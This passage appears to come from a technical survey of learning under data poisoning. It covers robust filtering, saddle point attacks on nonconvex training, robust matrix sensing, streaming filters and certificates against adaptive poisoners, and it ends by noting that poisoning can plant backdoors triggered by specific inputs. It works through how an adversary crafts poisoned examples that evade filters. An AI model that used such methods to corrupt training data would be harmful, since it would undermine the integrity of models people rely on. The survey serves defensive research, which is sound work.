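- The first works for any class and needs a subroutine that finds the classifier agreeing best with given labels. The number of examples is of order (V log(2/s) + log(1/δ))/s⁴, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For linear classifiers V is about d, but the subroutine is NP-hard in the worst case.
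- The second drops the subroutine. It requires hypercontractive inputs with constant A, and polynomials of degree ℓ that approximate the classifiers with a mean squared error of order s². It uses (A(d + 1) log(2/δ))^O(ℓ)/s³ examples.
- The third covers standard Gaussian inputs and uniformly random inputs of +1s and −1s. The polynomials need only a mean absolute error of order s, but the degree ℓ in the bound becomes order ℓ²/s⁴.

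The second and third versions combine the low-regret algorithm with filtering. In each round, a filter removes examples until certain weighted averages of low-degree polynomials are no larger than the clean inputs allow. Apart from a small initial loss, it removes at least as many corrupted examples as clean ones, which is also why the spectral filter works.

For a linear classifier with Gaussian inputs, the running time is d^Õ(1/s²), where the tilde hides logarithms. This is polynomial in d for any fixed s, but at s = 0.1 the exponent is of order 100, so the result shows only what is possible in principle. Klivans and colleagues used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to complete the proof of the second version and report that they checked it in full. The third version, for inputs of +1s and −1s, relies on a theorem they have not verified, from a collection of papers released by OpenAI.

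### The guarantees side by side

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors in the number of examples. The row for Awasthi and colleagues describes corrupted labels, and the last row describes linear classifiers.

| Result | What the adversary controls | Clean data | Guarantee | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, logistic | added examples | labels follow the model, bounded eighth moments | distance to w*: √(ε log d)/τ | d²/ε per step |
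| Diakonikolas and colleagues, hinge | inputs and labels | bounded second moments, few inputs near any hyperplane | excess loss: ε^(1/4) | d/ε |
| Awasthi and colleagues, logistic | labels | labels follow the model, sub-Gaussian inputs | distance to w*: ε log(1/ε) | d/ε² |
| Li and colleagues | inputs and labels, plus a shift at test time | bounded covariance | excess worst-case loss: ‖w*‖σζ√ε | d/ε |
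| Klivans and colleagues (2026) | inputs and labels | perfectly labeled, with clean unlabeled inputs available | misclassification: ε + s | d^Õ(1/s²) |

The guarantees measure different things, but two of them can be compared when a linear classifier labels the clean data perfectly. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the hinge loss bounds the misclassification rate. If no inputs lie on the boundary, scaling up the true parameters brings their hinge loss down to 0, and the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues allows parameters of any length. Sever's misclassification rate is therefore at most of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1% ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 + s for Klivans and colleagues. Sever's bound is weaker, but the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε and needs no clean reference sample.

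## What the guarantees mean for nonconvex losses

Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, so a small gradient limits how far the model can be from the best one. Sever's theorem and robust gradient descent also cover nonconvex losses, but there they guarantee only an approximate critical point of the population risk, as Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge. That point may be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, or a minimum much worse than the best one. Finding the global minimum of an arbitrary nonconvex loss is intractable even with clean data. Robust methods therefore aim to rule out saddles, which is enough for some losses because all their other critical points are good.

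### How a small gradient error holds training at a saddle

Take the loss

f(w) = w₁²/2 − w₂²/2 + w₂⁴/4,

whose gradient is (w₁, w₂³ − w₂). The gradient is zero at three points. Two of them, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are minima with f = −0.25. The third, (0, 0), is a saddle with f = 0, because the loss rises along w₁ and falls along w₂.

Suppose that poisoned data can move the gradient estimate by up to 0.1, which is σ√ε for σ = 1 and ε = 1%. When w₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1, the true slope along w₂ is less than 0.1, so the adversary can make the estimated slope zero. Gradient descent then shrinks w₁ and leaves w₂ where it is. Training ends within about 0.1 of the saddle, where the estimated gradient is zero but the loss is about 0.25 above its minimum. With the convex loss w₁²/2 + w₂²/2, the same error would leave the loss at most 0.005 above its minimum.

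The adversary can even make the saddle attract the parameters. At w₂ = 0.05 the true gradient along w₂ is about −0.05. If the adversary adds 0.1, the sign reverses and each step moves w₂ back towards zero. In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) call this a saddle point attack and the trap it creates a fake local minimum. They study distributed training, where rogue machines can choose new gradients at every step.

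A data poisoner has to fix his examples before training, but he can sometimes still turn a saddle into a true minimum of the poisoned average loss. In the example, he could do this by planting examples with loss 10|w₂| as 1% of the data, if the model allows such a loss. Their gradients always push w₂ towards zero and shift the average gradient by 0.1. They add only about 1 to the gradient variance along w₂, so Sever's filter, with its cutoff of 12σ², would delete nothing.

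If w₂ starts at a random value between −1 and 1, it lands in this trap about one time in ten. A larger gradient error widens the trap. The steepest slope between the saddle and the minima is 0.385, so an adversary who can shift the estimate by more than that can drive the parameters to the saddle from any starting point. With σ = 1, this requires about 15% contamination.

### Why the clean gradients must behave along the whole path

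For a strongly convex loss, training can tolerate a gradient error that grows with the distance from the best parameters, because the true gradient grows too. The true gradient of a nonconvex loss need not grow this way, so a large error in one part of the path can stop training. Suppose in the example σ is 1 near the saddle and the minima but 4 around w₂ = 0.5. The gradient error there can reach 0.4, while the true slope at 0.5 is only 0.375. An adversary can therefore hold w₂ at 0.5 on its way from the saddle to the minimum.

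A theorem about nonconvex training thus needs a gradient covariance bound at every parameter value the algorithm visits. Yin and colleagues prove their error bound at every point in the ball around the starting point that their algorithm can reach. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) assumes covariance bounds on a limited region and requires that the algorithm never leave it. The algorithm stays inside, for instance, if the gradient points outward whenever the parameters are large, since descent then pulls them back. Adding a penalty on the squared length of w gives any loss with bounded slope this property.

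Li and colleagues use a fine grid of parameter values, as in the regression proofs, to make the bounds hold at all points of the region at once.

### Second-order stationary points

The Hessian of a loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, and its smallest eigenvalue is the lowest curvature over all directions. A point is an (ε_g, ε_H)-approximate second-order stationary point if the gradient has length at most ε_g and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least −ε_H. In the example, the point (0, 0.1) is a 0.1-approximate critical point because its gradient has length 0.099. However, its curvature along w₂ is −0.97, so it does not meet the second-order condition for any ε_H below 0.97.

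The second-order test cannot distinguish a poor local minimum from a global one. Adding 0.1w₂ to the loss makes the minimum near w₂ = −1 about 0.2 lower than the one near w₂ = 1. The higher one still passes the test because it has zero gradient and positive curvature in both directions. In several problems, though, every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. Li and colleagues list matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix), matrix sensing, phase retrieval, dictionary learning and tensor decomposition as examples.

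### Escaping with gradients alone

On clean data, gradient descent can escape saddle points if the learner adds a small random push whenever the gradient is nearly zero. If the gradient has an error, a small push can fail. For example, in two dimensions, with a downward curvature of 1 and a gradient error of 0.1, a push to a random point within 0.2 of the saddle leaves the learner trapped 61% of the time. A push to a random point within 1 of the saddle reduces this to 13%.

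Yin and colleagues therefore use larger pushes and repeat them. With Δ as the gradient error, their algorithm works as follows.

1. Take descent steps with a robust gradient estimate until the estimate is no longer than 3Δ.
2. Push the parameters to a random point in a ball around the current point, then run a fixed number of descent steps.
3. If the parameters have moved far enough, treat the old point as a saddle and go back to step 1 from the new point.
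4. If several pushes in a row lead nowhere, return the old point.

The test in step 3 measures distance, so the learner does not need a robust estimate of the loss. In on the order of 1/Δ² steps, the algorithm returns a point where the gradient norm is at most 4Δ and the curvature is at least −γ. Here γ is of order Δ^(2/5) d^(1/5), where d is the number of parameters. Both the step count and γ are given up to logarithmic factors.

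A rough calculation shows where the dimension comes from. Let all smoothness constants be 1, and suppose that a saddle has curvature −γ along an unknown direction v. At a distance s along v, the slope is about γs, so the adversary can hide it as long as s is below Δ/γ. A random push of length r moves the parameters only about r/√d along v, so r has to be at least √d Δ/γ. The rest of the push is wasted and may raise the loss by about r². Escaping lowers the loss by about γ³, because the downward curvature may vanish after a distance of γ. The escape is therefore worth the push only if γ³ exceeds dΔ²/γ², or

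γ > (dΔ²)^(1/5).

If Δ = √ε, the right-hand side is (dε)^(1/5), which reaches 1 at 100 parameters when ε = 1%. A loss whose smoothness constant is 1 never has curvature below −1, so beyond 100 parameters the guarantee holds trivially, even ignoring its constant of 1,900. The proof also assumes sub-Gaussian gradients.

Yin and colleagues also prove that, in any dimension, no algorithm given only gradients with an error of Δ can guarantee a curvature above −√Δ/2. A dip with curvature −γ and width γ has slopes of at most about γ², so an adversary can hide it completely when γ² is below Δ. With Δ = √ε, the limit is of order ε^(1/4). When they wrote, it was not known whether any algorithm could reach this limit.

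### Estimating the Hessian as well

The Hessian of the population risk is the average of the Hessians of the individual clean losses, so a learner can estimate it the same way as the gradient. The learner writes each example's Hessian as a list of D² numbers, where D is the number of parameters, and runs a robust mean estimator on these lists. Li and colleagues do this under strong contamination. Let L_g bound the curvature of the risk, and let L_H bound how fast the Hessian changes. Each round of their algorithm has three steps.

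1. Estimate the gradient robustly. If the estimate g is longer than ε_g, move by −g/L_g and start the next round.
2. Otherwise estimate the Hessian robustly and compute its smallest eigenvalue. If it is below −ε_H, move a distance 2ε_H/L_H along its eigenvector, forward or backward at random, and start the next round.
3. Otherwise stop.

Because a small gradient remains, one of the two directions in step 2 may lead slightly uphill, and the adversary may have hidden which one. Choosing between them at random cancels the gradient's effect on average, and the negative curvature lowers the loss either way.

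If the gradient estimate is off by at most ε_g/3 and the Hessian estimate by at most 2ε_H/9, every gradient step lowers the loss by at least ε_g²/(6L_g), and every step along an eigenvector lowers it by at least 2ε_H³/(9L_H²) on average. Since the loss has a lower bound, the algorithm stops. At its final point, the gradient norm is at most 4ε_g/3 and the curvature is at least −4ε_H/3.

The robust gradient and Hessian estimates have errors of order σ_g√ε and σ_H√ε, where σ_g² and σ_H² bound the covariance of the clean gradients and Hessians. The algorithm therefore returns an (O(σ_g√ε), O(σ_H√ε))-approximate second-order stationary point, and neither bound grows with D unless σ_g or σ_H does.

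In the example with w₁ and w₂, suppose that both estimates are off by at most 0.1. The guarantee then allows a gradient of up to 0.4 and a curvature down to −0.6. This excludes every point with |w₂| below 0.36, including the saddle, but not the points between 0.36 and the minimum, because the slope there never exceeds 0.385. At ε = 0.1% the errors are about 0.03, so the final point must lie within about 0.13 of a minimum.

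Estimating the Hessian takes more data. A robust estimate of the mean of a k-dimensional vector needs about k/ε examples, so the Hessian, which has D² entries, needs about D²/ε, up to logarithms. The table compares the three approaches for σ = 1, or σ_g = σ_H = 1, without constants and logarithms. The figures in brackets are for ε = 1% and D = 1,000.

| Approach | Gradient at most | Curvature at least | Examples |
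|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradients only | √ε (0.1) | no bound | D/ε (10⁵) |
| Robust gradients and random pushes, Yin and colleagues | √ε (0.1) | −(εD)^(1/5) (−1.6) | D/ε (10⁵) |
| Robust gradients and Hessians, Li and colleagues | √ε (0.1) | −√ε (−0.1) | D²/ε (10⁸) |

With a million parameters, each example's Hessian would have 10¹² entries, so the method suits models of modest size.

### Low-rank matrix sensing

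In matrix sensing, the learner tries to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) describes it as a canonical setting for studying nonconvex estimation, related to matrix completion and quantum state tomography. Li and colleagues consider an unknown d × d matrix M* = U*U*ᵀ of rank r. Each clean example consists of a sensing matrix Aᵢ with independent standard Gaussian entries and a measurement

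yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M*⟩ + noise,

where ⟨A, M⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The adversary may replace both parts of an ε share of the examples. The learner writes the estimate as UUᵀ, where U has size d × r, and uses the loss

½(⟨UUᵀ, Aᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)².

Without noise, the population risk is half the sum of the squared entries of UUᵀ − M*. For a 1 × 1 matrix with M* = 1, this is ½(u² − 1)², which is twice the w₂ part of the earlier example plus a constant. This risk has minima at 1 and −1 and a critical point with downward curvature at 0.

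Gradient-based filtering fails at U = 0. Each example's gradient is (⟨UUᵀ, Aᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)(Aᵢ + Aᵢᵀ)U, which is zero there whether the example is clean or poisoned. A filter therefore has no differences to detect and accepts U = 0. But the risk has curvature −2s₁ at that point, however small ε is, where s₁ is the largest singular value of M*.

Li and colleagues describe an adversary who hides this curvature from an ordinary average. The adversary estimates M* from the clean data and plants examples whose products yA average −M*/ε. The average of yᵢAᵢ over clean data is M*, so the two cancel and the average Hessian at zero vanishes. Each planted sensing matrix is ordinary Gaussian noise plus a small multiple of M*. For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, this addition increases the matrix's length by at most 0.02%. In the space of all d² entries, however, the planted products are shifted in one direction by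 about 100 times the size of M*. This shift adds about 5,000% to the clean variance in that direction, so the spectral filter can find the planted examples if it has enough data to estimate averages in d² dimensions.

Known results about the risk show that the approximate second-order stationary point the algorithm finds lies near a global minimum. Let s_r be the smallest nonzero singular value of M*. If the gradient norm is at most s_r^(3/2)/24 and the curvature is at least −s_r/3, then U is within √s_r/3 of a global minimum. In the 1 × 1 case, these conditions imply that u is within about 0.01 of 1 or −1.

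### How much corruption matrix sensing tolerates

The tolerated contamination follows from these two thresholds. The learner must know an upper bound Γ that is at least 36 times s₁, and κ here stands for Γ/s_r. The clean gradients have a standard deviation of order rΓ^(3/2), and the clean Hessians one of order r^(3/2)Γ. Multiplied by √ε, the first has to stay below order s_r^(3/2) and the second below order s_r. These conditions amount to

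ε < 1/(κ³r²) and ε < 1/(κ²r³),

ignoring constants, and both hold if ε = O(1/(κ³r³)).

Even if M* has rank 1, κ is at least 36, so κ³ is at least 46,656 and the tolerated share of corrupted examples is at most about 0.002%, ignoring constants. The sample size is of order d²r²/ε, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, rank 1 and ε at that limit, this is nearly 500 million examples for a matrix with 10,000 entries.

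Near a global minimum, the learner can drop the Hessian and continue with robust gradient descent. The variance of the clean gradients is at most

8‖UUᵀ − M*‖² · ‖U‖²,

where the first norm is the root of the sum of squared entries and the second is the largest singular value. As in linear regression, the gradient estimate therefore sharpens near the solution. Without measurement noise, the gradient error is proportional to the remaining distance, so it shrinks to zero along with it. In the terms used for convex losses, β is 0, and the algorithm recovers M* exactly although part of the data is corrupt.

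If the noise has standard deviation σ below rΓ, the final error is of order κσ√ε. Above that level, the learner does not need descent. It takes one robust average of yᵢAᵢ and keeps the r leading singular vectors, which gives an error of order σ√ε.

### Evidence that the quadratic sample size is necessary

With unlimited computing time, about dr/ε examples would be enough, but Li and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms need about d², even for rank 1. Their lower bound is for statistical query algorithms, which work with estimated averages, and it concerns M* = uuᵀ with u of length about ε^(1/4). The adversary adds outliers so that, for each value of y, the sensing matrices have the same mean along the hidden direction as pure noise. To reduce the error in u below order ε^(1/4), which is the error of always answering u = 0, an algorithm then needs either a number of queries that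 grows faster than any power of d, or a query so precise that answering it from samples takes nearly d² examples.

The bound holds even under Huber contamination, but the required precision also contains a factor that weakens exponentially as ε shrinks, as in the regression bound of Adil and colleagues. The result is therefore informative only when d is very large or ε is not small.

The difficulty comes from the corrupted sensing matrices. If the adversary can change only the measurements yᵢ, about d examples suffice for a fixed rank. Protecting against one kind of outlier does not make the problem safe in general. Earlier work that Li and colleagues cite shows that an adversary can create bad second-order stationary points by adding sensing matrices, even with correct measurements, because the extra data distort the shape of the average loss.

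### Phase retrieval

In phase retrieval, which arises in X-ray imaging and crystallography, the learner recovers a signal x* from squared measurements y = (a·x*)² + noise. Squaring loses the sign of a·x*, so x* and −x* are equally good answers and the loss is nonconvex. *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval* (Buna and Rebeschini, 2024) applied robust gradient descent to this problem when both inputs and outputs are corrupted and the noise has a bounded fourth moment. It also handles noise with an unknown mean by first converting the data into a related problem. According to a later comparison in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (Das, Chatterjee and Batra, 2026), the algorithm takes exponential time. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) then gave an efficient method whose sample size grows almost linearly with the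 dimension.

Phase retrieval is a form of rank-1 matrix sensing, because (a·x*)² equals ⟨aaᵀ, x*x*ᵀ⟩, but it does not need d² examples. Each sensing matrix aaᵀ contains only d independent numbers, and a learner can find the direction of x* from d-dimensional vectors.

### Learning a single neuron

Das and colleagues extend this approach to the model

y = f(x·β*) + noise,

where f is a known function, β* has length 1 and the clean inputs are standard Gaussian. With a suitable f, this is a single neuron of a neural network. Their theorem covers GELU and Swish, two activation functions common in language models, as well as tanh, the logistic function and the square used in phase retrieval. GELU and Swish first fall and then rise, so methods for increasing functions do not apply.

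The first of the method's two stages roughly estimates the direction of β* from the vectors yx, whose mean square is larger along β* than in other directions. For f(z) = z² without noise, the mean square is 15 along β* and 3 in every perpendicular direction. A robust estimator finds a direction whose mean square is within a relative error of order √ε of the largest. At a small angle θ to β*, the mean square is smaller by a relative amount of only about θ², so the angle can be as large as order ε^(1/4). The estimate is an eigenvector v, which is determined only up to sign, so unless f is symmetric the learner must also choose between v and −v. The printed pseudocode omits this step.

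The second stage is robust gradient descent, which reduces the error to order σ√ε. It works if the first stage ends inside a region around β* where the population risk is strongly convex. Das and colleagues prove that such a region exists and that its radius R does not depend on the dimension. The curvature at β* is the smaller of E[f′(Z)²] and E[Z²f′(Z)²], where Z is standard Gaussian, and R must be small enough that the curvature stays at least half this value throughout the region.

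For f(z) = z², the curvature at β* is 4 and the condition gives R ≈ 0.03. The proof requires the ε^(1/4) error of the first stage to be below R, which limits ε to about one in a million. Other factors in the theorem lower this limit further. The tolerated fraction doesn't shrink with the dimension, but it is tiny. The proof is probably pessimistic, since the risk stays convex up to a distance of 0.42 from β* on the line towards the origin.

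The required sample size grows linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors, but the first stage also requires it to grow like 1/ε^(3/2). With d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is on the order of 10¹² examples. The error of σ√ε is also larger than the σε log(1/ε) that Awasthi and colleagues achieved for increasing functions with lighter-tailed noise.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) studies learning a neuron under a different kind of corruption, in which the adversary changes only the labels. The data come from several groups, and the goal is a low squared loss under the worst reweighting of those groups. The spectral filter would work against this goal because it tends to delete rare but legitimate examples.

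## Contaminated data streams and limited memory

The filters described so far store the whole training set because they return to it in every round. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent reads an example, uses it to update the parameters and then discards it. To filter such a stream, a learner has to judge each new gradient against a short summary of the earlier ones. The learner may also face an adversary who watches the training and adjusts the poisoned data in response.

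A filter over a full dataset needs about d/ε gradients of d numbers each to estimate a mean to within order σ√ε. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1%, that is a million gradients, or 10 billion numbers. Any method must store at least d numbers, because it has to hold at least one gradient. The algorithm in *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this minimum, storing d numbers times a power of log(d/ε) in one pass over the data. All earlier efficient algorithms whose error did not grow with the dimension needed memory of order d² or more.

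### Storing the filter instead of the data

A learner that cannot store the gradients that survive filtering can store the filtering rules instead. A rule that deletes every gradient whose projection on v exceeds t takes only d + 1 numbers to store, the entries of v and the threshold t. When a new gradient arrives, the learner applies all the rules so far and uses the gradient only if it passes. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a softer version, in which each rule lowers a gradient's weight and the learner keeps the gradient with probability equal to its final weight. The rules remove only a share of order ε of the total weight, so the learner discards few gradients.

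The usual spectral filter handles one direction per round and may need about d rounds if the outliers lie in many different directions. Each round adds a rule of d numbers, so storing the rules can again take about d² numbers. A streaming filter therefore has to finish in few rounds, which means acting on many directions at once.

Suppose the clean variance is 1 in every direction, and let B be the current covariance matrix minus slightly less than the identity. The eigenvalues of B then measure the excess variance in each direction. The algorithm scores a gradient g by

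‖M(g − μ)‖², with M = B^(log d),

where μ is the current mean. The high power singles out the directions with nearly the largest excess. With d = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, the power is 10. A direction with 95% of the largest excess keeps 60% of its relative weight in M, while a direction with half the largest excess keeps only a thousandth. One round of filtering therefore acts on all the worst directions together. The proof tracks the sum of the eigenvalues of B, each raised to the power 2 log d, and shows that every round shrinks this sum by a constant factor. About log d · log(d/ε) rounds are enough, up to constants.

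The matrix M has d² entries, so the learner does not store it either. Instead, it draws random vectors z whose entries are +1 or −1 and stores the products v = Mz. The average of (v·(g − μ))² over several vectors v approximates the score of g. For each round, the learner keeps these products, an estimate of the mean, and a count of how many times to apply the weight reduction.

### Finding the directions without a covariance matrix

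The learner computes Mz by multiplying z by B repeatedly, log d times. One multiplication by a covariance matrix needs little memory, because the result is the average of x(x·z) over centered gradients x. For each gradient, the learner computes the number x·z, multiplies x by it and adds the product to a running total. Differences between pairs of gradients, divided by √2, have mean zero and the same covariance as the gradients, so they can replace the centered gradients.

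The second multiplication starts from the result of the first, and the first batch of gradients is no longer in memory by then, so Diakonikolas and colleagues use a fresh batch for each multiplication. Every batch gives a slightly different matrix, and the errors build up over the log d factors, so the proof requires each matrix to have a relative error of at most about 1/√d. Reaching that accuracy takes about d²/ε gradients.

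Fresh batches can replace an earlier batch only if they follow the same distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore assume that an adversary picks a contaminated distribution before the stream starts, and that all examples are drawn independently from it. This distribution can be any within total variation distance ε of the clean one, so the adversary can remove probability from some values as well as add it to others, unlike in Huber contamination.

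### The price of a single pass

The single-pass algorithm's error is of order σ√ε, the same as for a filter over a stored dataset, but with 10,000 parameters and ε = 1% it needs about 10 billion gradients instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is an open question whether any algorithm with so little memory can use fewer. An algorithm that can read the data repeatedly needs only about d/ε gradients and also withstands strong contamination. The number of passes grows only as a power of log(d/ε).

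The logarithms are also large. With all unspecified constants set to 1 and a 10% chance of failure, the formulas for 10,000 parameters give about 190 rounds with 425,000 stored vectors each. The total is 80 million vectors, far more than the million gradients in the full dataset. By this estimate, the algorithm saves memory only above several million parameters. The work is theoretical, and much smaller sketches might be enough in practice.

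For regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the estimator in the robust gradient descent method of Prasad and colleagues. Each step uses a separate part of the stream, so T steps need about T·d²/ε examples. The variance of the gradients shrinks as the parameters improve, so the learner also has to try a range of variance bounds at each step to find the right one.

With Gaussian inputs of identity covariance and unit noise, the method recovers linear regression parameters to within an error of order √ε. It achieves the same for logistic regression if the true parameters lie in a ball of constant radius. For general inputs, the linear regression result requires, as usual, that ε times the squared condition number be small. Earlier low-memory streaming methods for regression could handle corrupted labels but not corrupted inputs.

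### Why a small batch cannot expose the poison

Running the spectral filter on each training batch and keeping nothing between batches would be simpler, but it can fail when batches are much smaller than the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters, batches of 100, and clean gradients with variance 1 in every direction, a typical clean gradient has length 100, so it contributes 100²/100 = 100 to the batch's variance along its own direction. This exceeds Sever's cutoff of 12, so the filter would trigger on every clean batch.

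Raising the cutoff to about 121, the typical largest variance in a clean batch of this size, stops the false alarms but fails to catch the poisoned gradients. One poisoned gradient at 100u, for a unit vector u, adds about as much variance as any clean gradient and shifts the batch average by 1 along u. The clean gradients together shift the average more, but in a different direction each time, so their effects tend to cancel over many steps, while the poisoned gradients shift it along u in every batch.

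Over a million examples, the poison would raise the variance along u to about 100 and leave it near 1 in other directions. A filter can detect this only if it has access to about d/ε gradients, or to a summary of that many.

### Clipping a heavy-tailed stream

Clipping treats each example separately, so it needs no summary of the data. The method of Tsai and colleagues for heavy-tailed streams stores only the parameters and the current gradient. Its step size at step t is 1/(τₗ(t + γ)), where τₗ is the strong-convexity parameter and γ is a delay that keeps the early steps small. For estimating a mean, τₗ is 1, and without the delay and clipping the rule computes the running average of the data. Single examples are sufficient because the steps shrink. Earlier methods kept the step size constant, so the latest gradients never lost their influence, and these methods needed batches nearly as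 large as the dataset to reach the same accuracy.

The delay can be long. For linear regression with 100 standard Gaussian features and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a γ of about 7 million. The error bound then improves on the starting point only after about 700 million examples, though the constants are probably pessimistic.

The guarantee fails when examples are poisoned, because the clipping threshold grows with the length of the stream. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that these results have no implications for corrupted data. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (Merad and Gaïffas, 2023) avoids the growing threshold by clipping at a quantile of the gradient norms, estimated from recent gradients. If the threshold is the 90% quantile and 1% of the gradients are outliers, the adversary can move it only between the 89.9% and 90.9% quantiles of the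 clean gradient norms.

The clipping method provably tolerates a share of outliers in the stream, even when the clean gradients have infinite variance. Because the step size stays constant, the parameters don't converge to a single point. They end up fluctuating in a small region for strongly convex losses and stay near points with a small gradient for nonconvex losses. But clipping limits only a gradient's length, not its direction, so the shift that poisoned samples can cause still grows with the dimension.

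### When the adversary can choose the timing

An adversary who controls 1% of a stream of a million examples and can choose their positions could fill the last 100 batches of 100 examples entirely with poison. No estimator that uses only one of these batches could recover the clean gradient. An adversary who fixes a distribution in advance cannot do this, because the poisoned examples then arrive at random times.

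Limiting the poisoned data in each batch also rules it out. Distributed training has such a limit if at most a fraction ε of the machines are dishonest, although those machines may adapt their gradients to the current parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues use their multi-pass filter to reduce the memory the central server needs in this setting. The server can request the same gradients several times, and the method assumes that a dishonest machine sends the same answer each time. Combined with the random pushes of Yin and colleagues, the method matches Yin and colleagues' guarantee for escaping saddle points, up to logarithmic factors. The honest machines' gradients must satisfy the filter's conditions, which requires many machines when d is large.

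An adversary who controls both the content and the order of a stream could defeat methods that rely on fresh batches. For example, the adversary could put outliers along one direction in odd batches and along another in even batches, so that repeated multiplication would not fully amplify either direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether any single-pass algorithm with memory below order d² can withstand such an adversary.

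### Predicting while the data arrive

In online regression, the learner must predict each response before seeing it. *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) lets the adversary choose every input xₜ after observing all earlier rounds. The clean response is w*·xₜ plus noise of variance σ². In each round, with probability ε, the adversary may replace the response. The paper's method requires clean inputs but, unlike the regression methods in earlier sections, does not assume that they vary evenly.

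The random timing is essential. If only 1% of the inputs were nonzero and the adversary could choose which 1% of responses to corrupt, he could corrupt all the informative ones, as in the earlier rare-feature example. With random timing, about 99% of the informative responses stay clean. Even with random timing, an adversary who could also change inputs could hide the true coefficient by making zero inputs nonzero and pairing them with responses of the wrong sign.

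Chen and colleagues alternate between least squares and a convex program that reweights the examples. For any ε below 0.499, the average squared difference between the predictions and the clean values w*·xₜ approaches at most order

σ²ε² log(1/ε),

and no method can do better than order σ²ε². The bound does not grow with R, the largest possible size of a clean prediction. This matters for tasks such as controlling a robot arm, where some actions require vastly more force than others but the noise is small.

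Regression with the Huber loss, or any other convex function of the residual, lacks this property. Chen and colleagues construct a case where its squared error is at least of order ε³Rσ. For ε = 1%, ignoring constants, this exceeds their own bound once R is more than about 460σ.

The same method extends to contextual bandits, in which the learner chooses one of K actions in each round, such as which advertisement to show, and sees only the loss of that action. In the long run, the average loss exceeds that of the best policy by an amount of order σε√(K log(1/ε)). With ten actions, σ = 1 and ε = 1%, this expression is about 0.07.

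### Certificates against an adversary who reacts

A certificate bounds the damage that any attack of a given kind can do to a particular learner. Earlier certificates for data poisoning assumed that the adversary prepares the poison before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives one for an adversary who sees the current parameters before choosing each poisoned example. The examples arrive one at a time, and each is poisoned with probability ε. Each poisoned example must lie in a set A, such as a ball around the clean mean.

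The adversary faces a Markov decision process, a problem of choosing actions when each action affects the next state. The state is the parameter vector w, the action is the poisoned example z, and the reward is a loss ℓ(w) that the adversary wants to be high on average. To bound this average, pick any function λ of the parameters, and let c be the largest value of

ℓ(w) + E[λ(w′)] − λ(w)

over all w and all z in A, where w′ is the parameter vector after the next update. At every step, the loss is then at most c plus the expected drop in λ. When the learner adds up these inequalities over many steps, all values of λ cancel except the first and last. The long-run average loss is therefore at most c, whatever the adversary does.

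For example, suppose a learner estimates a mean with the update w′ = 0.99w + 0.01z. The clean data have mean 0 and variance 1, and 1% of the examples are poisoned, with values between −10 and 10. With ℓ(w) = w² and λ(w) = 73w², the certificate c is about 0.026. An adversary who always submits 10 achieves an average squared error of 0.020, so the certificate is fairly tight. Without poison, the error would be 0.005.

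This certificate depends on how far away the poisoned points may lie, so it quantifies the weakness of plain averaging in high dimensions but does not fix it.

Bose and colleagues choose a learner's settings by minimizing the clean loss plus a multiple of the certificate, averaged over datasets similar to the one the learner will face. For linear classifiers with the hinge loss, the settings are the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on the length of w. If the penalty strength is s and no input is longer than 1, the updates never make w longer than 1/s, so the certificate has to cover only values of w within that length.

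They tuned the learner's settings on other pairs of handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, then tested it on telling 1 from 7 with up to 5% of the data poisoned. None of three attacks, two based on gradients and one on flipped labels, raised the loss above the certified level. Similar tests on photographs of clothing and objects gave the same result. In another test, a linear model predicted how helpful people would rate a chatbot's answers, using features from the language model BERT. Settings with poor certificates were also vulnerable to actual attacks.

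For estimating means, Bose and colleagues' defense adds random noise to each update. They report that it greatly lowers errors in tests with 20 dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with the setup, because the worst future loss is a convex function of the current estimate, so adding noise with mean zero can only raise it on average. Their certificates for classification do not rely on added noise, but they cover only linear models, and deep networks are left to future work.

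## Why the assumptions fail in deep networks

Sever's theorem covers nonconvex losses, so it can in principle apply to neural networks, but its assumptions about the clean gradients usually fail in networks of ordinary size. Even where they hold, a model at an approximate critical point of the clean loss can still have a backdoor, meaning that poisoning has made it misbehave only on inputs that carry a trigger.

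### Too many parameters for the data

The proofs require a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d/ε, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of contaminated examples. With 10 million parameters and 1% contamination, that is a billion examples, 20,000 times as many as the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The extra factors in Sever's general bound can raise the requirement to d²/ε, or 10¹⁶ examples.

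With only 50,000 examples, clean data alone can trigger the filter, as it can in small training batches. If the clean gradients have variance σ² in each of 10 million directions, a single gradient adds about 10⁷σ²/50,000 = 200σ² to the measured variance along its own direction, far above Sever's cutoff of 12σ².

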